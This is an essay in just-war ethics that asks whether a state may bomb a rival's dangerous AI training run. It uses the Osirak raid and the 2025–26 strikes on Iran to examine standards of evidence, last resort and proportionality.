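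Courts have long had to act on uncertain evidence, and their standards of proof can be compared with a simple formula. Let *a* be how bad it is to attack a harmless project, and *m* how bad it is to miss a dangerous one. If the only goal is to minimize expected harm, a government should attack only when the probability that the project is dangerous is above *a* / (*a* + *m*).

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives 10/11, or about 91%, close to Dipert's figure. This standard suits the 200 people in the data centre, because a frightened government will decide what happens to them and they will have no lawyer or appeal. But a criminal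 court doesn't risk the end of the world when it acquits someone. If A had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the run would kill everyone, it could never act on a 10% danger, or even a 60% one.

In most civil cases, judges ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This is the right standard when both mistakes are equally bad, since *a* and *m* are then equal and the formula gives 50%. It also produces the fewest mistakes overall. For A, the standard is too lax because it would permit bombing a facility that is 49% likely to be harmless, and too strict because it would forbid action against a 49% chance of extinction.

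The alternative is a standard of evidence that falls as the stakes rise. People often use one, for example when they evacuate a building because of a bomb threat that is probably a hoax. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that governments guard against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. But they are arguing for a treaty, and evacuations and inspections don't kill anyone. A risk that easily justifies licences and inspections may not justify bombing, just as the evidence police need to search a house may not be enough to convict its owner.

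Taken literally, the formula is also far too permissive. If A weighs only 200 deaths from the raid against eight billion from the project, leaving wider harms for the full calculation of expected harm, it may attack whenever the danger exceeds one in 40 million. LeCun, a famous sceptic, puts the danger at under one in 10,000, which could still be hundreds of times higher than that threshold, so even his estimate might permit the raid. Nobody can tell one chance in 40 million from one in 40,000. Crawford would also object that the test would be easiest to pass for the government that was most afraid.

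Dipert multiplies the probability of the attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting, but requires each to meet a substantial minimum, so an enormous harm can't make up for a negligible probability. This is the most sensible version of a standard that requires less evidence as the stakes rise, although he doesn't justify any exact minimum.

Before attacking B's AI project, A ought to be much surer about what B is building than about whether it would cause a catastrophe. If A is wrong about what B is building, it will have killed people who were not liable to attack. So A should be about 90% sure on this point, as Dipert suggests, especially since better spying or an inspection could settle much of the doubt. If A is right about the project, B may be wronging people by imposing the risk, even if the catastrophe would never have happened, just as a man wrongs his sleeping neighbour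 by playing Russian roulette on him. A therefore needs good reason to believe that the risk is serious, but doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

But a witness to Russian roulette can count the revolver's chambers, whereas A has only a guess of 10%. Other informed people would give a figure a thousand times lower or nearly ten times higher. Before A relies on its guess, it should at least have experts from outside its government, including sceptics, examine the evidence about this particular run, and it should hear B's engineers' reply. After a single warning sign, A is 27% confident in the first claim, well short of 90%. If its confidence reaches 90% and its experts still stand by their 10% estimate, the chance that the run will kill everyone is 9%.

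## Testing whether force is the last resort

Even with a just cause and good evidence, State A must not bomb the data centre while a less harmful option has a reasonable chance of averting the danger. Most governments that start a war claim to have met this requirement. The claim is easy to make, partly because people use "last resort" in two senses.

### Last in time, or the least harmful means

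Force can be a last resort in two senses. In the first, a government may fight only after it has tried everything else and failed. In the second, it may fight only when force is necessary, meaning that no less harmful means has a reasonable chance of working, whether or not anybody has tried one. Writers often merge the two into one test. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, for instance, says a state may use force only if peaceful alternatives "have been exhausted or are reasonably unlikely to prove successful". A state could meet the second half of that test without having tried any alternative.

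Taken literally, the first reading rules out every war, because a government can always send another envoy or propose another conference. Walzer has made this objection himself. The first reading also obliges people to try things they know will fail while the danger grows. And it assumes that anything short of war is milder than war, which isn't always true. The economic sanctions of the 1990s did far more harm to ordinary Iraqis than Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor did.

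These objections don't defeat the necessity reading, but it depends on a prediction, often made by someone who already wants to attack. A minister can always say that talking to B would be useless. The best evidence that he is right is a sincere attempt that failed. So the first reading is still useful as a rule about evidence. If an alternative is easy and safe to try, a government shouldn't rely on its own guess that it would fail.

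An alternative also doesn't have to be certain to work. A's strike has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, so A can hardly reject negotiation because it might fail. Suppose negotiation has a 40% chance of success, and A bombs the site only if the talks fail. This plan has a 70% chance of stopping the project and only a 60% chance of requiring a strike, assuming that the strike will still be possible after the talks.

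The requirement also applies to the choice between kinds of force. A might sabotage the computers or cut the power supply instead of bombing the building. It could also warn the 200 people an hour before bombing, which is enough time for them to leave but not for B to move 100,000 chips. If A wants to bomb without warning, it has to explain why these methods wouldn't work.

### When the chance to act ends before the danger begins

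The last chance to stop a danger sometimes comes long before the danger is imminent. According to the last-window argument, force may be necessary at that point.

In *Just Strike*, Huntsman (2018), a major in the American air force, develops this argument for military commanders. He imagines a ship that springs a leak just after leaving port for the Arctic. Unless it turns back within five minutes, all six people aboard will drown. The captain refuses to turn, and the crew can save themselves only by killing him. In a second version, the ship is far from land when the crew discovers a slower leak. It will take a couple of days to sink, but the journey home takes 48 hours, so they must turn round within the hour. Huntsman thinks the crew may kill the captain in both versions. He concludes that the decision has to be imminent but the harm does not.

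Some lawyers agree. An article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, argues that the need to use force must be imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* quotes a list of factors that includes whether the state will have other opportunities to act with less harm to bystanders. This suggests that a window can close either because a later attack would be impossible or because it would do terrible harm to people nearby.

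The argument seems right. McMahan's conspirator case depends on it, because the victim will be paralysed within a week and can't wait until his enemy arrives. But the argument only explains why a state may act early against someone it is otherwise entitled to attack. Huntsman also requires good reason to believe that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, and that striking is not disproportionately risky in moral terms.

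He illustrates the first of these extra conditions with a story based on a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. In his version, the Soviet commander has almost no time left to respond, but she doesn't believe the alarm because she reasons that a real American attack would involve at least fifty missiles. She therefore has no credible threat to act against, despite the time pressure. Similarly, State A has a deadline, but B is not poised to attack anyone.

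Huntsman's third ship has a pump that will probably keep it afloat, but there is a 20% chance that the pump will fail once the ship is too far out to return. He thinks even this risk makes it permissible for the crew to kill the captain. This case is closer to A's situation, because A's fears will probably not come true either. But the captain is forcing the risk on the others, and killing him harms nobody else. In A's case, the captain's counterpart is in another city, and the bombs would mostly kill people whose role is more like that of the ship's cook.

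### Israel's raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq had wanted a different type that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France refused. Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build an atomic weapon, although Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

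Israel tried other means before bombing Iraq's reactor. Its agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in April 1979, and they may also have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq. An American diplomat recalled in a cable published by the National Security Archive (1981) that Prime Minister Menachem Begin had repeatedly asked the United States to stop France and Italy from helping Iraq. The diplomat was convinced that Israel had planned a raid for autumn 1980 and called it off because Iranian aircraft attacked the site first.

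On Sunday 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in less than two minutes. In Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government said its sources had told it the reactor would start operating at the beginning of either July or September. It argued that bombing the reactor after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people, which no Israeli government could have considered. Begin said on the radio that it was virtually "now or never", according to JTA's *Israel Planning Protest to U.S. over Hasty Charge over Raid on Iraq*. The government had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away, and it claimed that none of them was hurt. But the raid killed four people, including a French technician, according to Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against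 Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*.

Walzer discussed Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in *No Strikes*, his September 2002 article in The New Republic against invading Iraq. He wrote that some people cite the raid as a justified preventive attack that came close to being preemptive. They argue that the danger from Iraq was still some way off, but that striking at once was "the only reasonable action against it". Walzer seems sympathetic to this argument in Israel's case, because Iraq was formally at war with Israel and openly hostile, but he doesn't quite endorse it. He says that if it applied to Israel in 1981, it did not apply to the United States in 2002. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz quotes the passage as though it were Walzer's own verdict in *Imminence is no longer the criterion for military preventive action*, a defence of the attack on Iran. He also misdates it to 2022 and leaves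 out the part about the United States. Walzer thought the example strengthened the case for inspections, since UN inspectors had later supervised the destruction of Iraqi materials that would have been dangerous to bomb.

The reactor was about to start up, but there would still have been time to stop an Iraqi bomb after that. Ruys notes that, by Israel's own account, Iraq could not have had one before 1985, and that experts disagreed about how dangerous the fallout from a later raid would have been. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) gives estimates from the time that range from a year or two to ten years. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

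Reiter thinks the inspectors would probably have caught Iraq anyway. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians worked there every day. They would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and cut off the supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency had planned another inspection for later that June. But Iraq had kept the agency's inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying that the Iranian raid had made the site unsafe. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that his colleagues believed they could evade inspections, although he later conceded that cheating with that reactor was difficult.

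Historians also doubt that the raid slowed Iraq down much. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to show that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a new secret weapons programme that was on the verge of success ten years later. Reiter dates the search for a bomb earlier than she does, but he too thinks the raid may have increased Saddam's commitment. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site.

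Begin didn't have the Iraqi scientists' memoirs, and he had good reason to fear Saddam's intentions. Still, he could have waited for the June inspection and pressed France's new president, François Mitterrand, to supply fuel that was less suitable for weapons. France decided to insist on such fuel that December. Begin was running out of time to bomb one reactor with limited harm, but he treated this as the last chance to stop Iraq's whole nuclear programme. State A could easily make the same mistake, because its chance to strike is limited to one building, and B may be able to continue elsewhere.

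### Alternatives to bombing an AI project

State A has six months to try other means. As of October 2026, people have proposed or begun several that could apply to a dangerous AI project, but most have little or no track record with AI.

An inspection agreement would help most, because it could establish what B is building. No two states are known to have agreed to inspect each other's training runs, so the evidence comes from weapons inspections. Iraq is a more encouraging example than its reputation suggests. UN inspectors found and destroyed many weapons there in the early 1990s, and American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Walzer thought that the inspections had collapsed because no government was willing to enforce them, and that only the American threat of war revived them in 2002. He therefore wanted to send the inspectors back with "visible and overwhelming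 force" behind them. After the invasion began, Walzer (2003) wrote that something less than war could have met the threat. But AI is harder to inspect than a reactor, because inspectors would need continuing access to the chips to see what the chips are computing.

Chip controls can't stop this run because B already has its chips, but they could make it harder for B to rebuild or try again. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese companies have kept producing strong models. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, controls will also cause shorter delays over time.

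Sanctions are usually slow and often fail. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues classified 40 of 115 cases from the twentieth century as successes, but the political scientist Robert Pape checked those 40 and accepted only five. Sanctions would have to do enough damage to change the minds of B's leaders within six months, which seems unlikely if those leaders expect AI to make the country rich.

After a summit between their presidents, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The agreement, which includes a channel for AI incidents, is too new to have a track record. Talks alone can't stop a training run, but they would let one government show the other its evidence and ask for an inspection, and State A has done neither.

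If A fears domination, B could also try to reassure it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, which may get powerful AI first, could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use it to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or build limits into its AI systems and chips. But a country with overwhelming power may stop caring about its reputation, and its leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States would gain such power. Rivals would probably be unsure, though, whether any country can gain it and whether the United States would abuse it, so making them modestly more confident in American restraint might be enough to prevent a war. Such reassurance wouldn't help if A fears that B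 will lose control of its AI, because B's good intentions don't make the system safe.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience, which includes stronger cyber defences, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery plans. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, which would give societies time to adapt. This approach may work against terrorists with AI or a rival that is slowly pulling ahead. It would probably do little against a sudden loss of control over AI, since a system far more capable than its opponents could presumably get round their defences.

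None of these measures by itself is likely to stop B's run within six months. An inspection is the most promising, especially if A shows B its evidence and makes clear what may happen if B refuses. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that B would agree, but A would lose almost nothing by asking.

### What A gains by waiting three months

Suppose B agrees to an inspection that will take three months. The run is still due to start three months after that, but there is a 5% chance that A loses its opportunity to strike in the meantime, perhaps because B starts early or moves its chips. A is 27% sure that the project is the kind it fears. If A strikes now, the chance that it bombs a harmless site is 73%. If A waits, the chance that it loses the opportunity to stop a real project is 5% of 27%, or about 1.4%.

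For 1,000 alarms like this one, the expected results are as follows, if the inspectors make no mistakes and A strikes every real project it still can:

| | Strike now | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sites bombed | 730 | 0 |
| Deaths at harmless sites | 146,000 | 0 |
| Real projects struck | 270 | about 256 |
| Real projects that get through while A waits | 0 | about 14 |
| Nuclear wars started by the strikes | 20 | about 5 |

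Real inspectors would make mistakes. If they were only as reliable as A's first warning sign, which catches 90% of real projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, A would still bomb about 35 harmless sites. About 39 real projects would get through, most of them missed by the inspectors.

With perfect inspectors, striking now does less expected harm than waiting only if missing a real project is more than about 54 times as bad as bombing a harmless one. A can't justify refusing to wait merely by pointing out how terrible extinction would be. Bombing a harmless site kills 200 people and also brings a 2% chance of nuclear war, while missing a real project brings at most a 10% chance of extinction, some of which would have remained even after a strike.

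Waiting has this value only if A would call off the strike after learning that the project is harmless. If A's leaders mean to bomb the site whatever the inspectors find, waiting for an inspection cannot improve their decision.

### False deadlines and insincere offers

An attacker who wants to skip the alternatives can claim that time has run out. Walzer observed in 2002 that "now" seemed to be "a fairly elastic term" in Washington. He wrote that if officials believed Iraq was about to get a nuclear weapon, spending months threatening war without starting it was something like criminal negligence. If they could wait that long to invade, they could also wait for inspectors.

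Begin's deadline fell just before the Israeli election of 30 June 1981. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* reports that he struck when he did because he feared his party would lose. Chaim Herzog, who led the opposition's campaign committee, said on television that the election had influenced the timing, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. The polls only partly support this. Begin's party trailed by 14% to 44% in January, but it led by 38% to 33% in a poll taken before the raid, according to Time's *Attack*. Begin may have sincerely believed that nobody else would order the attack. But in that case his deadline depended partly on when he might leave office, and the other party's reluctance to bomb Iraq was not a reason to think that Israel had run out of alternatives.

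An attacker can also bring the deadline forward by making threats. If A talks openly about bombing the data centre, B may hurry to start the run or hide its chips, and A may then say that it can't wait any longer. People argued about the deadline again after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. A writer for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law called the attack "the last feasible opportunity". A critic quoted in The Times of Israel's *Do Tehran's nuclear program and terror proxies legally justify Israel's attack* pointed out that negotiations were still under way.

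A government can also make an offer hoping the other side will refuse it. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands that it had written to be unacceptable. Before the Iraq war, The Nation asked in *No Case for War* what incentive Saddam had to readmit inspectors while Washington remained committed to overthrowing him. The magazine also complained that the United States had used the previous inspections for spying, and proposed inspections free of US influence, with a promise to abide by the findings.

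An ultimatum can be sincere, because a threat may be the only thing that persuades the other side to talk. But A's offer is a real alternative to force only if A would hold back if B agreed. B needs enough time to reply, and it should be able to agree without giving A's companies all its secrets. A would be more believable if it proposed neutral inspectors and admitted them to its own data centres too. If A demanded that B surrender every chip within days, B's refusal would be very weak evidence that peaceful means had failed.

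### When nobody can see the last moment

A minister in A may reply that this makes more sense for reactors than for AI. Engineers know roughly when a reactor will start. An AI system that helps design its successors might go from harmless to uncontrollable in a few weeks, perhaps during a run that looked ordinary, and no satellite would show when it happened. If A waits for a clear deadline, the deadline may pass before A recognizes it. Dershowitz similarly argues that the world waited too long with North Korea, which then built a nuclear arsenal.

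The minister is right that A can't be sure the chance of losing the window during the inspection is only 5%. If it were 50%, inspecting first would let a real project through in 13.5% of cases. Striking now would still hit a harmless site in 73% of cases, but it would do less expected harm than inspecting first even if missing a real project were only about five and a half times as bad as bombing a harmless one. Someone who expects very sudden progress therefore has a much stronger reason to strike early.

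But if nobody can tell when the last chance to act will come, the argument for attacking now works equally well at any time. A could have used it last spring, and B could use it tomorrow to justify attacking A's data centres. Mazarr sees the same uncertainty as a reason not to attack. Because there is no obvious point at which to strike, he doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify a war. He also fears that two countries watching each other for that point would be in constant danger of going to war by mistake.

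Governments could make the last moment to act easier to recognize by agreeing on it beforehand. They might, for example, ban training runs above a certain size until inspectors have examined them. A state that broke the rule would give the others a clear warning while they still had time to respond.

State A has a fairly clear date, because B's run starts in six months, and A hasn't yet asked B for anything. Bombing the site now would fail the test of last resort on both readings. If the run were a few days away, B had rejected a fair offer of inspections, and A had no workable way to sabotage the run, A could reasonably claim to have no less harmful means left.

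## Estimating success and proportionality

A state with a just cause, good evidence and no milder means left may still have to hold back, because an attack can do more harm than it prevents. The criteria of reasonable chance of success and proportionality address this risk.

Whether a strike succeeds depends on its aim. State A's pilots succeed if they destroy the data centre, but A's government wants to avert a disaster. If the strike has a 50% chance of stopping B's project, and there is an 80% chance that another project brings the same danger anyway, the strike has only a 10% chance of removing the danger.

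No theorist has set a generally accepted minimum probability of success. A surgeon may attempt an operation that works one time in ten if her patient is dying and has agreed to it, but A would be risking the lives of people who have not agreed. Some philosophers would drop probability of success as a separate test, because the expected benefit of an attack already takes it into account. That seems mathematically right, but a separate test is still useful because it forces a government to say what it wants to achieve before it attacks.

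### Weighing harm to liable and innocent people

McMahan divides proportionality into two parts. Narrow proportionality compares the harm that liable people suffer with the harm their conduct has made them liable to. If a man is about to break someone's arm, the victim may break the attacker's arm to stop him but may not kill him, even though the attacker is entirely at fault. Wide proportionality compares the harm to people who aren't liable to any harm with the good the attack does.

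If B's run really threatens everyone, killing the executive who recklessly approved it would not be excessive, and his death would count for little in the decision. But a canteen cook's death would count in full, and most of the 200 people in the data centre, like almost everyone who would die in a nuclear war, are more like the cook.

Most people also think that saving slightly more innocent people than one kills doesn't justify the killing. Suppose a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would let her turn it, but far fewer would be comfortable with her killing ten people to save eleven. The usual explanation is that killing is worse than letting die, but philosophers disagree about how much worse, so nobody can say exactly how large A's margin has to be.

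The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a state may count only some of a war's benefits but has to count nearly all its harms. A government can't justify killing people by saying the war will end a recession, but a recession caused by the war would count against going to war. So A can count the lives it might save from extinction, but not the profits its own AI companies would make without a competitor. If the site turns out to be harmless, A also has to count as a harm the loss of any medicines B's researchers would have found there.

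A should count the people who would die if B retaliated, because A knows about that risk when it orders the strike. B's leaders would share the blame for launching the missiles, but that doesn't excuse A. Similarly, someone who punches an armed drunk in a crowded bar can expect him to start shooting, and the other customers have a complaint against both men.

### Expected deaths from the strike

To compare the harms, A can calculate expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die in some outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The strike averts this many:

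*Deaths averted = chance that the alarm is true × chance of extinction × chance that the strike works × chance that no other project brings the same danger × world population*

Suppose first that the alarm is certainly true, so the run has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The strike stops the run half the time, which would cut the risk by 5 percentage points if no other project brought the same danger. But another project does so in four-fifths of those cases, so the strike cuts the risk by only 1 point. With a population of about 8.3 billion, that is an expected 83 million lives saved. If A is only 27% sure the alarm is true, as it is after a single warning sign, the expected number falls to about 22 million.

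The run will either kill everybody or not, and the figure of 83 million deaths is an average over those possibilities rather than a possible death toll. It includes only people alive now, not future generations.

A has to weigh this against the 200 deaths on site and a 2% chance of nuclear war. Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Most would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. In these models, smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so harvests fail. A 2% chance of 2 to 5 billion deaths is 40 to 100 million expected deaths.

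These estimates are disputed. They assume that countries stop trading food. Scientists at Los Alamos also calculated in 2018 that much less soot from a war between India and Pakistan would reach the stratosphere. A nuclear war could also end after a few explosions. If it killed 50 million people and caused no famine, the expected death toll from A's strike would be only 1 million.

The table shows what happens if the chance of extinction is much lower or higher than A believes. The expected death toll of a nuclear war is 40 to 100 million in every row.

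| Chance of extinction, if the run is what A fears | Deaths averted if the alarm is certainly true | Deaths averted if A is 27% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 million | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 83 million | 22 million |
| 95% | about 790 million | about 210 million |

People who agree on everything else in the calculation can still reach opposite conclusions about a strike if they disagree about how likely extinction is. For someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky, the case for a strike is strong even if the warning is doubtful, while for someone who puts the danger at 1%, the case against it is strong even if the warning is certain.

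Using A's own estimate of 10%, the strike fails the test after one warning sign, because it averts 22 million expected deaths but causes 40 million. If A becomes 90% sure of what B is building, the strike averts about 75 million expected deaths, and the result depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. More generally, the strike averts more deaths than it causes only if the chance that this run kills everyone is above about 5%, for a war that kills 2 billion people, or 12%, for one that kills 5 billion. A also needs a margin above these thresholds. If it must save five people for every innocent person it kills, as in the tram example, the chance that this run kills everyone must be at least 24%.

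The other figures matter as much. The next table keeps the 10% chance of extinction and changes one other number at a time.

| Change to the case | Deaths averted if the alarm is certainly true | Deaths averted if A is 27% sure | Expected deaths from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 million | 22 million | 40–100 million |
| The risk of nuclear war is 0.2% | 83 million | 22 million | 4–10 million |
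| The risk of nuclear war is 10% | 83 million | 22 million | 200–500 million |
| The strike has a 20% chance of working | 33 million | 9 million | 40–100 million |
| The chance of another dangerous project is 50% | about 210 million | 56 million | 40–100 million |
| The chance of another dangerous project is 98% | 8.3 million | 2.2 million | 40–100 million |

Nobody can measure any of these inputs. No AI has caused an extinction, and no country has bombed a nuclear power's data centre in peacetime. Ukraine's raids on Yandex's data centres didn't set off a nuclear war, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so we can infer little from those raids about how B would react to a surprise attack. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war at 2% can't show that a colleague's estimate of 0.2% or 10% is wrong, and that difference alone is enough to reverse the verdict.

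A could object that the tram is a poor comparison, because the people who might die in a nuclear war are mostly the same people the strike might save from extinction. If the alarm is certainly true, the strike lowers an average person's risk of dying in the catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raises her risk of dying in a nuclear war by between 0.5 and 1.2 points. This is a bit like taking a medicine with a dangerous side effect. If the reduction is clearly larger than the increase, she has a reason to accept the strike even though nobody asked her. The objection has some force, and it would justify a smaller margin. But the risks aren't spread evenly. People in the big cities of A and B would be in much more danger than people in rural Argentina, and the 200 people in the building would almost certainly die while gaining almost nothing.

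### What the attacks on Iran achieved

The best recent evidence about how preventive attacks turn out comes from two campaigns against Iran. The first, in June 2025, lasted twelve days. The second began on 28 February 2026 and had not led to a settlement by early December.

On 13 June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and missile forces and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enriched enough uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. In March, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to hold a sixth round of talks in Oman on 15 June, but the talks never took place. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at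 an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The fighting killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran then restricted the work of international inspectors, who could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If A's strike destroys the building and B hides what is left, A could likewise know less about B's project than it did before.

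Dershowitz and other commentators who disagreed about whether the attack was justified mostly argued about last resort. Beres's earlier claim that a war would be more dangerous once Iran had nuclear weapons is an argument about proportionality, because it compares the harm of a war now with that of a worse war later. The argument holds only if the later war is likely and the early attack would prevent it. The June 2025 campaign did not prevent another war between Iran and both Israel and the United States the following year.

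That war opened with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* quotes American officials on their aims. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, wanted to destroy Iran's ability to project military power in the region and perhaps beyond. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, listed Iran's air force, its navy, its capacity to launch missiles, and its missile and drone factories. Rubio didn't list the nuclear programme, although much of the later debate was about whether the attackers had destroyed enough of it.

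The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in mid-June. Homeland Security Newswire's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* describes how these agreements collapsed within weeks. Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States struck back, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. Iran then shut the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar. The United States blockaded Iran's ports. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father, called revenge "the will of the nation".

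Diplomats met again at the United Nations in September without a breakthrough, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that, about nine months into the war, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. CBS News also reported that, in early December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the other side met all seven of Iran's conditions, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

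Hussain (2026) reported in *No victory, no defeat* that by June the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. By October the dead included 21 American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians. The United States had also used up many of the interceptor missiles it would need in a war elsewhere. Another war began in March between Israel and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. A UN human rights report accused both of war crimes, and Israel rejected the report as biased.

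Whether the war succeeded depends on which aim one considers. Homeland Security Newswire says the war achieved much of what Colby and Rubio set out, by sinking Iran's navy and badly damaging its missile forces, but may have made it easier for Iran to project power beyond its borders. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, thinks the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, argue that Iran had more leverage in the June negotiations than before the war, because it could close the strait and had fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues instead that Iran is still losing in the long run, although it calls final victory unattainable.

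For a just war theorist, sinking a navy counts as a benefit only if it spares people from unjust attacks, and since February Iran has attacked more countries than it did in the previous year. Defenders of the war can reply that a stronger Iran would have done worse later, but nobody can check this. They could also say that it's unfair to judge the decision with hindsight, but the attackers should have expected Iran to close the strait and to fight on after losing its leaders. Iran had been threatening the closure for decades and, as Shuker and Milburn point out, had been preparing since 2005 to keep fighting after such a loss.

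Iran is an imperfect guide to A's decision because it has no nuclear weapons, it was openly hostile to Israel, and the 2026 campaign was vastly larger than a raid on one building. But the campaign does show that the country under attack helps to decide how long a war lasts and where it spreads. The table for the invented case leaves out conventional war. If the raid had a 20% chance of starting one that killed 10,000 people, that would add 2,000 expected deaths, which is ten times the number on site but tiny compared with 40 million. More worryingly, months of fighting would give A and B many more chances to start a nuclear war, so the 2% estimate for nuclear war may be too low.

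### When governments are likely to attack AI projects

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines when states would go to war over AGI, not whether they should. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

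Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out in his newsletter:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power a government expects
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands from a stronger rival

An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that has fallen behind can expect to catch up, so it has less reason to attack. Leaders who expected a rival to destroy them, and thought they could prevent it without a general war, "might roll the iron dice".

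The attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely is also one of the hardest to justify. A state that already has AGI and bombs a rival to remain the only state that has it is usually protecting its rank, which isn't a just cause. Fear that the rival would lose control of its system would be a better reason, if the state could explain why it trusts its own. The variables also describe what leaders believe, and leaders can believe in a decisive advantage on very little evidence. A government can also consider an attack worthwhile because most of the harm falls on other countries' civilians.

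The second and third variables depend partly on the target. Burdette and Demelash suggest that states could discourage attacks by spreading AI development over many protected data centres. If B did this, the strike's 50% chance of working would fall, and A would have to bomb more places, killing more people. Mazarr thinks the United States and China would each already have to hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory, and he doubts that either could do so without nuclear weapons. The invented case therefore favours an attacker more than a real conflict between these two countries would.

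### The effect of a strike on the race for AI

A strike that stops B may only buy time, and its value then depends on what people do with that time.

A strike has some value even if it only delays the danger. In 40% of cases, the strike works but another project brings the danger later. With a 10% chance of extinction, that postpones about 330 million expected deaths. If the delay is three years and people who die lose 40 years of life on average, this is worth as much as averting about 25 million deaths. Adding this to the 83 million gives 108 million, so if A is certain the alarm is right, the strike's expected benefit slightly exceeds its expected harm, even if a resulting nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. If A is 27% sure, the total is only 29 million, and the strike is still disproportionate.

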